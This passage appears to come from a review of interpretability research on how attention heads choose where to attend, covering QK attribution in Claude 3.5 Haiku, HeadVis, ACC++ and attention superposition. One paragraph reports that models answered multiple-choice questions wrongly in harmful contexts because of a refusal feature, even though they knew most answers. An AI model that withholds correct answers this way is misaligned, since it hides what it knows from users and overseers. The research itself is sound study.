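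This is the most direct evidence that a legible model can reveal something about an ordinary one, but it comes from only two steering experiments on a four-layer model. They show that the dense model has a direction that affects its choice of quotation mark, and that the sparse model helps researchers find it. Like other steering results, they don't show that the dense model normally relies on this direction as the sparse one does. An ablation guided by the sparse circuit would help test that. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, because explaining everything a frontier model does would cost too much.

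Korznikov and colleagues tested a related idea about MLPs, that an ordinary neuron responds to many unrelated things because it does the work of many specialised ones. They trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse MLPs. Each of its neurons mainly combined about 150 neurons in the sparse MLP, and one mixed body parts with expressions of time. The experiment shows how such mixtures can arise, but it can't show that they arise this way in ordinary models, whose MLPs have no sparse MLP to imitate.

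A legible model can also be used to test interpretability tools, even if it doesn't resemble an ordinary model. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which features a sparse autoencoder should find. In the sparse MLP, the output is by design a sum of the vectors of 8 known neurons. Korznikov and colleagues used these known vectors to compare sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. The average cosine similarity between the true vectors and the closest learned ones was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also scored higher at other sparsity settings. Both methods may well recover less on an ordinary model, because this MLP's output really is a sparse sum and the dictionary was exactly the right size.

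## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to attend in a multiple-choice question

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, answers "B" when a prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. To do this, the model has to pick out the right option and copy its label. In early 2025, researchers at Anthropic could trace how the model copied the label but not how it chose the option, because the choice depends on where the attention heads attend and their method took the attention weights as given.

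### What attribution graphs leave out

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a model's computation on one prompt with an attribution graph. The nodes are the input tokens, the features active on the prompt, the possible outputs, and error terms for what the features fail to capture. An edge shows how much one node adds to another. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the MLP blocks with a large dictionary of features. Each feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and all later layers.

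Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights at the values they had on the prompt, so that every edge in their graphs is a linear effect. An edge between two positions then shows what information the heads moved, but not why they attended there. For the World War II question, the graph shows that Haiku answered "B" mainly because of a feature for tokens that follow "(B)". A token like this follows every option's letter, so the feature doesn't explain why Haiku chose B. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in cases like this.

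The researchers found three features that seemed to be active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features mattered. They guessed that attention heads at the end of the prompt attend to a "correct answer" feature and copy the letter stored with it. They also considered an alternative, in which the model gives the letter "B" and its answer "1945" a shared marker and uses it to attend directly to the letter.

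Earlier studies had narrowed down where in a model the choice happens. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) traced the prediction of a particular answer letter to a few middle layers. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) studied select-and-copy heads and proposed the query-key match in these heads as a better measure of what a model knows than the letter it outputs. But knowing which layers or heads matter doesn't explain which properties of an option they respond to.

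### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, answer that question with a method called QK attribution. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream vectors at the query position $i$ and the key position $j$ as sums:

$$x_i=b+\sum_k f_k\,u_k+e_i,\qquad x_j=b+\sum_l g_l\,u_l+e_j$$

Here the $u$ are feature directions, $f_k$ and $g_l$ are the strengths of the features at the two positions, $b$ is a constant vector, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ are reconstruction errors. If $M=W_QW_K^{\top}/\sqrt d$, the attention score is

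$$x_iMx_j^{\top}=\sum_{k,l} f_k\,g_l\,(u_kMu_l^{\top})+\text{terms containing } b \text{ or } e$$

Each term in the sum pairs one feature at the query with one at the key. The terms add up exactly to the score, so one can sort them by size and read the labels of the largest. A term that pairs the query's constant $b$ with a key feature shows that the head favours this feature whatever the query is. A term containing an error has no readable label on at least one side.

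Suppose two features are active at the end of the World War II prompt: "about to answer a multiple-choice question" with strength 2 and "the question asks for a date" with strength 1. At "1945", the feature "correct answer" has strength 1 and the feature "a year" has strength 2. These features and numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the constants and errors.

| Query feature | Key feature | Product of strengths | Interaction $u_kMu_l^{\top}$ | Contribution |
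|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to answer | Correct answer | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| About to answer | A year | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Asks for a date | Correct answer | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Asks for a date | A year | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The score for "1945" is 7.6. The other two options are also years but lack the "correct answer" feature, so each scores 4.4. If the head could attend only to these three tokens, the softmax would give 0.925 of the attention to "1945" and 0.038 to each of the others.

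The largest term, 4.0, does not separate the options because all three have it. It only makes years score higher than other kinds of token. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains scores but not the competition between positions. They can compute the terms, including negative ones, at every position, but someone still has to compare the lists by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere.

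Position can also change the terms. Many current models use rotary position codes, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The matrix $M$ then changes with the distance between the two tokens. For example, if a query and key line up in one pair of coordinates and contribute 3.0 there, they contribute 1.5 at a distance that rotates them 60 degrees apart. Kamath and colleagues give their formula for attention without these codes and say the approach extends to the common variants.

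### Finding the heads that matter

A model has many heads, and most of their scores have little to do with a given answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much of each edge in the attribution graph passes through each head. For an edge from a source feature to a target feature at another position, the loading of head $h$ is

$$a_s\,a_t\,\alpha_h\,(v_sW_V^hW_O^hv_t^{\top})$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the two features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, and $\alpha_h$ is the attention weight that the target's position gives to the source's. As with a head's output, the attention weight alone is a poor guide, because the loading also depends on what the OV circuit writes.

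The formula works only if a single attention block lies between the two features. In the earlier graphs, an edge could span many layers, and information could pass through a chain of heads. With 32 heads in a layer, plus the residual path that bypasses them, there are 33 ways through each attention block. Four layers allow $33^4$ (about 1.2 million) routes, not counting those that pass through other positions.

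To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between features in adjacent layers. An edge can still include contributions from several heads, but not from a chain of heads across layers. But the edges must now pass through the original MLP blocks, which aren't linear, so a value calculated for one prompt may hold only for that prompt. Two alternatives that add features for the attention blocks themselves accumulated larger errors across layers, and error nodes came to dominate the graphs.

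### Why Haiku repeats "Aunt Sally"

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the literal induction circuit, an earlier head marks "Sally" as the token after "Aunt", and a later head attends to the token with that mark. Haiku does something similar with more general features.

The heads that copy "Sally" attend to it partly because it is a name and partly because a feature marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. That feature gets its information from heads that attend from the first "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it. Their scores come mostly from a match between features for first names at the query and features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the key. So these heads act as previous-token heads here, but their scores also depend on the kind of word. Kamath and colleagues left position out of this analysis, although it probably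 matters when a text mentions several aunts.

To test the explanation, researchers reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of the important heads, so the OV circuits could still copy "Sally" if the heads attended to it. Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted common aunt names instead. Removing the features from the whole model would have given weaker evidence, because it could also have damaged the information that the heads copy.

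They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to get this effect. Their explanation is that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts attending to it instead. When they froze the attention weights of the heads they were not steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many.

Fewer heads are involved in models with fewer attention links. Draye and colleagues compared attribution graphs from ordinary GPT-2 and their thinned version. The thinned model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of the attribution.

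A single attention score can also combine separate matches. When the aunt's name is Mary Sue and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". A feature for "Mary" at the query matches one for "token after Mary" at the key, while features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak. An attention map would show one large weight on "Sue", but not the two independent matches that produced it. Kamath and colleagues call even this description a "dramatic oversimplification", because other pairs of features also contribute.

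Query features can determine which operation takes place. Haiku answers "grand" when asked in French for the opposite of "petit". Features for "small" at one position feed features for "large" at another through a limited group of heads, and "opposite" features help set those heads' queries. Suppressing the "opposite" features in the queries made Haiku much less likely to say "grand", and it began to predict "petit" or synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

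### The "correct answer" features

In the World War II question, a fairly small group of heads carries the information about "B". Their attention scores come largely from a match between a query feature that signals an upcoming multiple-choice answer and key features that mark a correct answer. The query's constant term also interacts with the "correct answer" features. The heads therefore favour correct answers in general, and more strongly when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer.

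Kamath and colleagues tested this by steering the "correct answer" features in the keys. They steered at the tokens from the start of one option's content to the start of the next option's, including the next option's letter. In one experiment, they suppressed the features on option B. In two others, they also added the features to option A or option C. Haiku's answer changed as a result, which they took as confirmation of the mechanism.

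This explains how Haiku gets from a marked option to a letter, but not how it marks the right option, which matters more for understanding why Haiku got the history right. The graph suggests that the "correct answer" features combine a feature for 1945 as the end of the war with features for "end of World War II" in the question. Error nodes hide the inputs from other positions, so the researchers could not trace the computation further.

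A post on the forum LessWrong, *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, argues that such features can't be the only main mechanism. If the options come before the question, the causal mask prevents the vector at "1945" from containing anything about the question, so no feature there can mark 1945 as correct. The post also compares prompts in both orders in Llama 3 models, using the heads with the largest direct effects on the answer, and finds signs of a similar mechanism with both orders.

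The argument about the causal mask is sound, but the evidence from heads is weaker. According to the post, the list of heads covers only direct effects, and the same heads might serve two different mechanisms. The "Mary Sue" prompt shows how this could happen, since one of its scores contains two independent matches. A head might match "correct answer" features when the question comes first, and match the year 1945 in the query with the same year in the key when the options come first. The steering results for Haiku come from a prompt with the question first, so they don't conflict with the post. Running QK attribution on the same question in both orders could show whether the mechanism changes.

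Query features can also keep the heads from attending to the correct option. In a study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series where Anthropic publishes much of this research, models gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in harmful contexts. A single refusal feature at the query kept the relevant heads from attending to the correct option. Suppressing that feature alone restored accuracy to 93%, which suggests that the models knew most of the answers.

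### Is a banana yellow?

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues looked for but found no clear evidence that Haiku first works out a banana's color and then compares it with the color in the prompt.

Working back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and working back from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both features received strong inputs from "banana". These inputs were too similar to explain the different answers, but they differed in which attention heads carried them.

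Concordance heads attend from the color to "banana" when the color fits, and discordance heads do so when it doesn't. The table shows how the matches affect their attention scores and what the heads output when they attend.

| Heads | Banana and yellow | Banana and red | Feature that the output promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance | Raises the score | Lowers the score | Plausible properties of things |
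| Discordance | Lowers the score | Raises the score | Discordant statements |

Here the choice of head carries information that the source features do not. The original attribution graphs couldn't show this because they added up the contributions of all heads.

The researchers tested the circuit on the yellow banana example by reducing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, but only in the inputs to these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could change the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, and that Haiku accepts the statement only if every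 aspect matches, so one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

The concordance and discordance heads also help Haiku check sums. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23 and "No" when asked whether 18 + 6 = 23. At "23", query features for numbers spaced five apart interact with the feature for "5" or "6" at the second number. This interaction raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores when the sum is correct, and the effects reverse when it is incorrect. Again, the researchers found no clear sign that Haiku computed the sum and compared it with 23.

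The eigenvalues of $W_QW_K^{\top}$, which don't depend on the sparse autoencoders, tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. Roughly, when a query and key point the same way along some direction, a positive eigenvalue raises the score and a negative one lowers it. This is consistent with the heads detecting agreement and disagreement. It doesn't rule out that Haiku computes the answer separately, in parts of the activations that the features fail to capture.

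### What else the answer-selection head does

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied one of Haiku's multiple-choice heads more closely, which they call the answer-selection head. They used a tool for viewing heads across a large sample of ordinary text. None of the texts on which this head was most active contained a multiple-choice question. Such questions are rare in the data, so it would be surprising if the model used a whole head only for them.

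In other texts, the head seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. For example, it helps select a label in sentiment classification and is active in a dialogue between two speakers. The OV circuit always does much the same thing, copying what the model has stored at the chosen token, but the QK circuit uses different features each time. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice questions is never active together with the key feature for sentiment.

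This could mean that the head has many unrelated jobs or one general job. The researchers first looked for groups among its activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. If a head had several distinct jobs, its queries, keys and outputs might fall into separate clusters. For this head, each set formed one continuous cloud. The head could still have several jobs, because the differences between them could lie in directions with little variation.

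They then looked for other features that the head's key matrix maps to nearly the same direction as the "correct answer" feature. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other settings. These features are almost at right angles to one another in the residual stream, so the rest of the model can distinguish them, but this head barely does. The query side showed the same pattern.

Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they aren't fully convinced. They checked only a few examples, and "relevant content that the model is about to repeat" is too vague to predict what the head will do on a new text. The result means that "looks for the correct answer" describes the head on the multiple-choice question and shouldn't serve as its general name, but it doesn't undermine the steering test on that question. The next section covers a head that clearly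 has several functions.

Another of Haiku's heads shows more clearly what each of the two circuits does. In a poem with one line ending in "dream" and a later one ending in "gleam", the head attends from the last token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It matches these by sound. The largest term in the score pairs a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head can't be matching words, because "gleam" has not appeared before. It then copies the line break exactly, as a literal induction head would.

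Both heads also show what QK attribution can miss because it examines one pair of positions at a time. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. The scores for a single pair would look ordinary, and the rule would be visible only in a text that contained both kinds.

### Comparing matching and non-matching keys

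The work on Haiku relies on feature dictionaries that Anthropic trained for its own model, but researchers elsewhere can look at similar evidence in open models. For example, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the top pairs of query and key features for Qwen3-1.7B, using replacement attention layers that a team at Fudan University trained. Other researchers have split attention scores without a dictionary, which avoids the dictionary's reconstruction errors.

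Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a property that a person has chosen, such as belonging to the category a prompt asks about. They collect queries $q$ together with keys $k$ that match them on this property and keys that don't, and calculate

$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}[q^{\top}k\mid\text{match}]-\mathbb{E}[q^{\top}k\mid\text{no match}]$$

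Here $q^{\top}k$ is a matrix containing the product of every entry of the query with every entry of the key. Anything that affects both groups equally cancels in the subtraction. A singular value decomposition of the result gives pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, in order of importance. The number of pairs needed to capture 99% of the matrix's squared size estimates how many dimensions the property occupies.

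In small attention heads trained on artificial data with a known answer, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions when the head had enough room for all the properties. When the head had too little room, it packed the properties into shared dimensions, and the method could not separate them.

In Llama-3.1-8B, some heads pick out items of a requested category, such as fruit, from a mixed list. Each category took up a single dimension, but this count may be weak evidence of how the model represents categories. If queries for "fruit" hardly vary with the items in the list, the average of the products is close to the product of the averages, and the difference automatically has only one dimension.

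The interventions are more convincing. Swapping the category part of the keys between a requested item and one from another category moved much of the attention to the other item, while swapping a random part of the same size had far less effect. Some attention stayed on the requested item, so the head must also use properties that the method had not isolated.

A second set of prompts listed nine objects in labelled boxes and asked which box contained one of them. This task resembles the alternative that Ameisen and colleagues considered for multiple-choice questions, in which the model has to connect a letter with its content. Lee and colleagues found that Llama makes the connection through the object's place in the list, which usually takes up two or three dimensions, and through the object's identity, which takes up nine or ten. Swapping either part of the keys moved some attention to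 the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it.

The researchers also split the query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, and calculated how much each added to the attention scores. In one example, the head relied more on identity than on order, but a substantial part of some scores came from the remainder. If the order and identity parts overlap, the split depends on which one is removed first. Since the researchers have to choose the properties beforehand, the method is better for testing a hypothesis than for finding something unexpected, such as Haiku's discordance heads.

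### Directions in a head's own weights

A head's weights also supply candidate directions. The singular value decomposition of its QK circuit is

$$W_QW_K^{\top}=\sum_k\sigma_k\,p_k^{\top}r_k$$

where each $p_k$ is a direction for queries, $r_k$ is its partner for keys, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, asked why these directions often seem to correspond to features. They trained a small model in which they could observe the features directly. A head that had to respond to a particular pair of features learned to align its strongest pair of directions with them. Training also moved the important features towards right angles with the others, which reduced interference and made it possible for several pairs to align.

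The researchers couldn't observe the true features in real language models, so they tested whether a few directions account for most of the difference between a token's score and the average score of the other tokens, as they should if the directions match features. In the Pythia-160M heads that help identify the recipient in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", one to four pairs of directions were typically enough to reach this difference. This concentration developed during training and disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the directions.

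Counting how many terms it takes to reach the total is a lenient test, because negative terms can cancel out positive ones. With terms of 5, 4 and −4, the first alone equals the total, even though the other two are nearly as large. The comparison with random rotations, which used a different measure, is better evidence that the directions are special, but it doesn't establish that each direction corresponds to a feature people would recognise.

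### Testing the attention weight itself

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses these directions in a method called ACC++. For a head that attends from one token to another, the method splits the vector at each of the two positions into the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier heads and MLP blocks. It then splits each of these components along the head's singular directions. Each candidate signal is the part of one component that lies along one direction.

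Unlike QK attribution, ACC++ ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax. It removes them in order until the weight falls below a threshold, and the removed candidates form the explanation. The "1945" example shows why the softmax matters. Removing the query feature "asks for a date" takes away the largest term but lowers all three options' scores by about the same amount, so the weight on "1945" falls only from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing "about to answer a multiple-choice question" reduces it to 0.379.

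ACC++ also handles rotary position embeddings by applying the rotation to the token vectors first. One fixed matrix can then describe an attention head at every distance between tokens, although the vectors now depend on position.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced the signals back through three models performing the task of identifying the recipient, and compared the resulting graphs with those from ACC, an earlier version of the method. They then had a language model write a short description of each signal and test it on other texts. The last column shows the share of descriptions that fitted texts with a strong signal reliably better than random texts.

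| Model | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ | Signals with a description that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The smaller graphs are a clear improvement, since they still account for the same attention under the method's own test. The evidence for the descriptions is weaker. Beating random texts is an easy test, and more than two thirds of the signals in the largest model failed it. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal. On the World War II question, it might find the block that marks 1945 as correct, but it wouldn't show how that block identified the year.

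In GPT-2, one head in layer 9 attends to the recipient's name whether that name comes first or second in the sentence. ACC++ showed that the head uses different signals in the two cases, which an attention map would not show. When the name comes second, the head responds to a signal written by several earlier heads and described as "second item in a parallel pair". That signal can't identify a recipient named first, and in that case the head relies on broader cues about parallel structure.

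## Heads that do several jobs, and jobs shared among heads

Researchers usually find an attention head by studying one task, and name it after that task. But prompts for one task contain few of the tokens and features the head might respond to, so the name may not describe what the head does on other text. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer-selection head, for instance, is also active on several other kinds of text. Some jobs may also be split among several heads in a layer.

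Luger and colleagues studied the answer-selection head with HeadVis, a tool that starts from a large sample of ordinary text instead of a task. It shows where a head attends in many examples and which tokens most often send and receive its attention. For any two tokens, it can also list the pairs of features that contribute to the attention score between them, as in the QK attribution method of Kamath and colleagues. Anthropic published the tool in May 2026. A month later, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

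### Line breaks, split words and years

One of Haiku's early heads helps it track line width. The head attends from a newline to the previous newline and computes the length of the line between them, with help from heads in the preceding layer that count characters. Luger and colleagues found that this head also does two other things in ordinary text. Haiku's tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret". The tokenizer also splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

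These three behaviours could still be a single job for the head, since different tokens can produce similar queries and keys. The researchers therefore collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote most, and looked for the directions in which they varied most. All three sets separated into clusters for newlines, words and years, unlike those of the answer-selection head. The three behaviours also covered most of the examples the researchers looked at, so they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning it does several unrelated jobs.

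Luger and colleagues then put different years into one fixed prompt and found that the head attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986. There was no sign of this limit in the attention maps or in the QK attribution, which paired a query feature for the last three digits with a key feature for "1", a match that would fit every year up to 1999. An attribution breaks down a score the head has already produced, so it can't show that the same kind of match will fail on another input. They don't explain the limit, and it may differ in other prompts.

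### Several jobs without superposition

In superposition, a model represents more things than it has separate units for by spreading each of them over several units. An MLP neuron with several jobs relies on this because it has a single activation $a$ and a fixed output vector $u$, so it always writes $a\,u$. If $u = (1, 1)$ and the neuron's activation is 2 for both Korean text and academic citations, it writes $(2, 2)$ in both cases. Later layers can tell the two apart only by also reading other neurons.

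A head writes $\alpha_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O$, and the direction of this vector depends on the token it attends to. For example, a head could write $(2, 0)$ when it attends to the "1" of a year and $(0, 2)$ when it attends to the first piece of a word. Later layers can then distinguish the head's jobs from its output alone. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, though they haven't determined whether the line-width head is. If it is, one could separate its jobs without considering the rest of the layer.

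Polysemantic heads seem to be common. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated that about 90% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small do at least two different things. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer on the outputs of all its heads, placed end to end. Each feature's direction $d_i$ therefore contains one slice $d_{i,k}$ per head, and the share of head $k$ in feature $i$ is

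$$\frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j\|d_{i,j}\|}$$

For every head, they inspected the ten features in which it had the largest shares. In only 14 heads were all ten closely related.

The 90% figure depends on what a person considers related. Under this method, Haiku's answer-selection head might count as having several jobs because its uses look different to a reader, even though they may all be one general job. The top features of one head in layer 10 suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text and completes the random-looking codes at the end of picture links. Kissane and colleagues checked this without the autoencoder, using made-up examples of each task. On both tasks, ablating this head raised the loss more than ablating any other head in the layer.

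### A head that attends to what doesn't belong

Luger and colleagues had more trouble interpreting a head in one of Haiku's middle layers. It attends mostly between places, and sometimes involves people and sports teams, but the pairs made little sense at first. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. In sentences the researchers then wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. It also attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe.

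A test of this used 185 generated sentences, each of which named five cities and claimed that all five were in one country, when one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

They also computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city, using one short phrase or sentence for each. They then subtracted the average query over all countries from each query, and the average key over all cities from each key. The table compares these vectors with the ones in the residual stream.

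| Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| A country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| A country's query and other countries' cities' keys | +0.01 |

The head's matrices therefore turn a mild similarity into a strong opposition. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression, because the head lowers the scores of cities in the set and has little effect on the score of the city outside it. Softmax weights depend on relative scores, so the outside city's share of attention rises. If four domestic cities score −2 and the foreign city scores 0, the foreign city gets 0.65 of the attention among the five, even though nothing raised its own score. That score alone therefore doesn't explain the large weight.

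In ordinary text the pattern was much harder to see. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having a laugh, with a weight of 0.87. In the QK attribution, the largest term paired an Ivory Coast feature at the query with a Zambian feature at "a". The attention fell to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 0.10 when they replaced it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital.

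A head in an earlier layer put the Zambian feature at "a". It attends from "a" to Chikumbuso, the name of a Zambian charity mentioned earlier in the passage, and its OV circuit writes the Zambian features that the same-set suppression head then reads. This is K-composition, as in the induction circuit. It makes an attention map of words misleading, because the suppression head was attending to information about Zambia that happened to be stored at "a".

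The swap is good evidence that Zambia matters, but same-set suppression doesn't fully explain the 0.87. When Luger and colleagues tried the other 51 African countries, the median attention was only 0.27, so something more specific to Ivory Coast must have contributed. The case for the earlier head also depends on its output. A more direct test would remove that output at "a" and check whether the attention from "Ivory" falls. The researchers think they have isolated only part of what this head does with places.

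### Jobs that several heads might share

In the Zambian passage, two heads worked one after the other, each with its own task. Attention superposition differs in that several heads share one attention behaviour, and none shows it clearly alone.

*An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* shows how two heads can divide up the tokens that matter. Each head learns a ranking of these tokens and attends to the highest-ranked one present. The two heads learn opposite rankings, so if one ranks the tokens A, B, C, the other ranks them C, B, A.

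| Tokens present | Head preferring A | Head preferring C |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| B and C | B | C |
| A and C | A | C |

Together, the two heads always attend to both tokens. But each head attends to B in some texts and not in others, and one can't tell why without knowing what the other head attends to.

The evidence from real language models is less direct. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention* (2025), used a multi-token transcoder, a separate network that learns to predict a layer's output from the vectors at all positions. It first computes the strength $f_k(j)$ of each feature $k$ at each source position $j$. It then moves that strength to position $i$ with a mixture of the model's own attention weights:

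$$z_k(i)=\sum_j\left(\sum_h c_{kh}\,\alpha^h_{ij}\right)f_k(j)$$

Here $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and the learned number $c_{kh}$ measures how much feature $k$ relies on that head. At position $i$, the transcoder writes $z_k(i)$ times the feature's output direction.

Jermyn and colleagues trained such transcoders, with 100,000 features, on an 18-layer model, and compared them with versions in which each feature could use only one head. The restricted versions usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Their features were also harder to interpret, and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition, but cautioned that all these results were preliminary.

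Some of the extra features may simply be duplicates. Suppose two heads both attend from "Ada" to an earlier "Byron" and copy it. One feature that can use both heads is enough to represent this, while the restricted transcoder needs a separate feature for each head. Twice as many features are then active, even though each head's job is clear. An unrestricted feature can also subtract one head's attention pattern from another's to fit patterns that no single head has. The attention between unrelated tokens is harder to explain by duplication, because duplicate features should still be interpretable.

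*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a quarter of its learned attention units draw on several of the original heads. Its detailed example is open to the same doubt. One unit in Pythia-160M predicts "you" when that word followed the current token earlier in the text. Two heads in layer 5 contribute about equally to this unit, and both are recognisable induction heads.

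Heads that seem to share a job can also have different ones. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues found features suggesting that one of them specialises in longer matches. On repeated random tokens, this head's prefix-matching score was below 0.3 when only one token matched and above 0.7 when two or more did. The other head scored about 0.7 with only one matching token. The researchers then changed one token in real texts with longer matches, so that only one token still matched. The specialised head's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head still scored 0.43.

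In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues wrote that they were more confident that attention superposition exists, both across heads and across layers. A year later Luger and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, still suspected that heads share some jobs but wrote that "we have no confirmed example in a real LLM." These statements are compatible because a better fit from combined heads suggests that sharing happens somewhere in the layer but doesn't identify any shared job. Luger and colleagues want an example of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. Haiku's line-breaking heads don't qualify, because each can be interpreted on its own.

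The evidence for sharing across layers seems weaker. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together. For the same error, it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders. But both layers compute their values from the residual stream, which carries much of the same information from one layer to the next. A joint autoencoder could need fewer active features for this reason alone, even if the heads in the two layers never did the same job.

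### Four ways to take an attention layer apart

If heads are the wrong units, researchers can try to learn better ones. The methods in the table all leave the original model unchanged, unlike training a model to be sparse.

| Method | What it learns | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output sparse autoencoder | Features in the combined output of a layer's heads | Why the heads attended where they did |
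| Multi-token transcoder | Features at the source, and the mixture of heads that moves them | Where the model's own attention weights come from |
| Low-Rank Sparse Attention | Thousands of small heads that replace the layer | What each of its attention circuits responds to, since many small heads share one |
| QK diagonalisation | Matched query and key features that reproduce the attention weights | What information the heads move |

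Kissane and colleagues used attention-output sparse autoencoders, which are the easiest to train because they need only one position at a time. When they replaced a layer's attention output in GPT-2 Small with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 76% to 99% of that output's benefit to prediction, depending on the layer. They judged about 80% of a sample of features interpretable.

The features helped answer a question about sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave the bottle to". GPT-2 has to continue with "Mary", the name that appears once. Wang and colleagues had found that some heads detect the repeated name and write a signal about its position, which stops later heads from copying that name. Nobody knew what the signal contained, but it could have been the name's place in the text or the distance between its two occurrences.

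Kissane and colleagues removed the features of layer 5 one at a time and found three whose removal noticeably weakened the preference for the right name. All three were active on repeated names and seemed to depend on whether the name had first appeared before or after "and". They came mainly from an induction head, whose attention map would have looked like ordinary induction in both cases.

They tested this without the autoencoder by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from other prompts. In one set of prompts, they changed the names, added an opening sentence and put extra words between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the preference for the correct name, compared with setting the outputs to zero. In another set, they changed only "and" to "alongside", which preserved just 43%.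 This suggests that the signal depends heavily on "and" and hardly at all on absolute position or distance, though other cues seem to help too. Later work with a different method described a GPT-2 signal as "second item in a parallel pair", which fits this finding well.

Different heads may produce the same attention-output feature on different prompts, whereas each feature of a multi-token transcoder has a fixed set of heads. Researchers can also inspect a transcoder feature both where the information starts and where it arrives. Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer the transcoder for these reasons. One of their transcoder features attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. But the transcoder uses the original model's attention weights, so it can't explain why the model attended to the 2.

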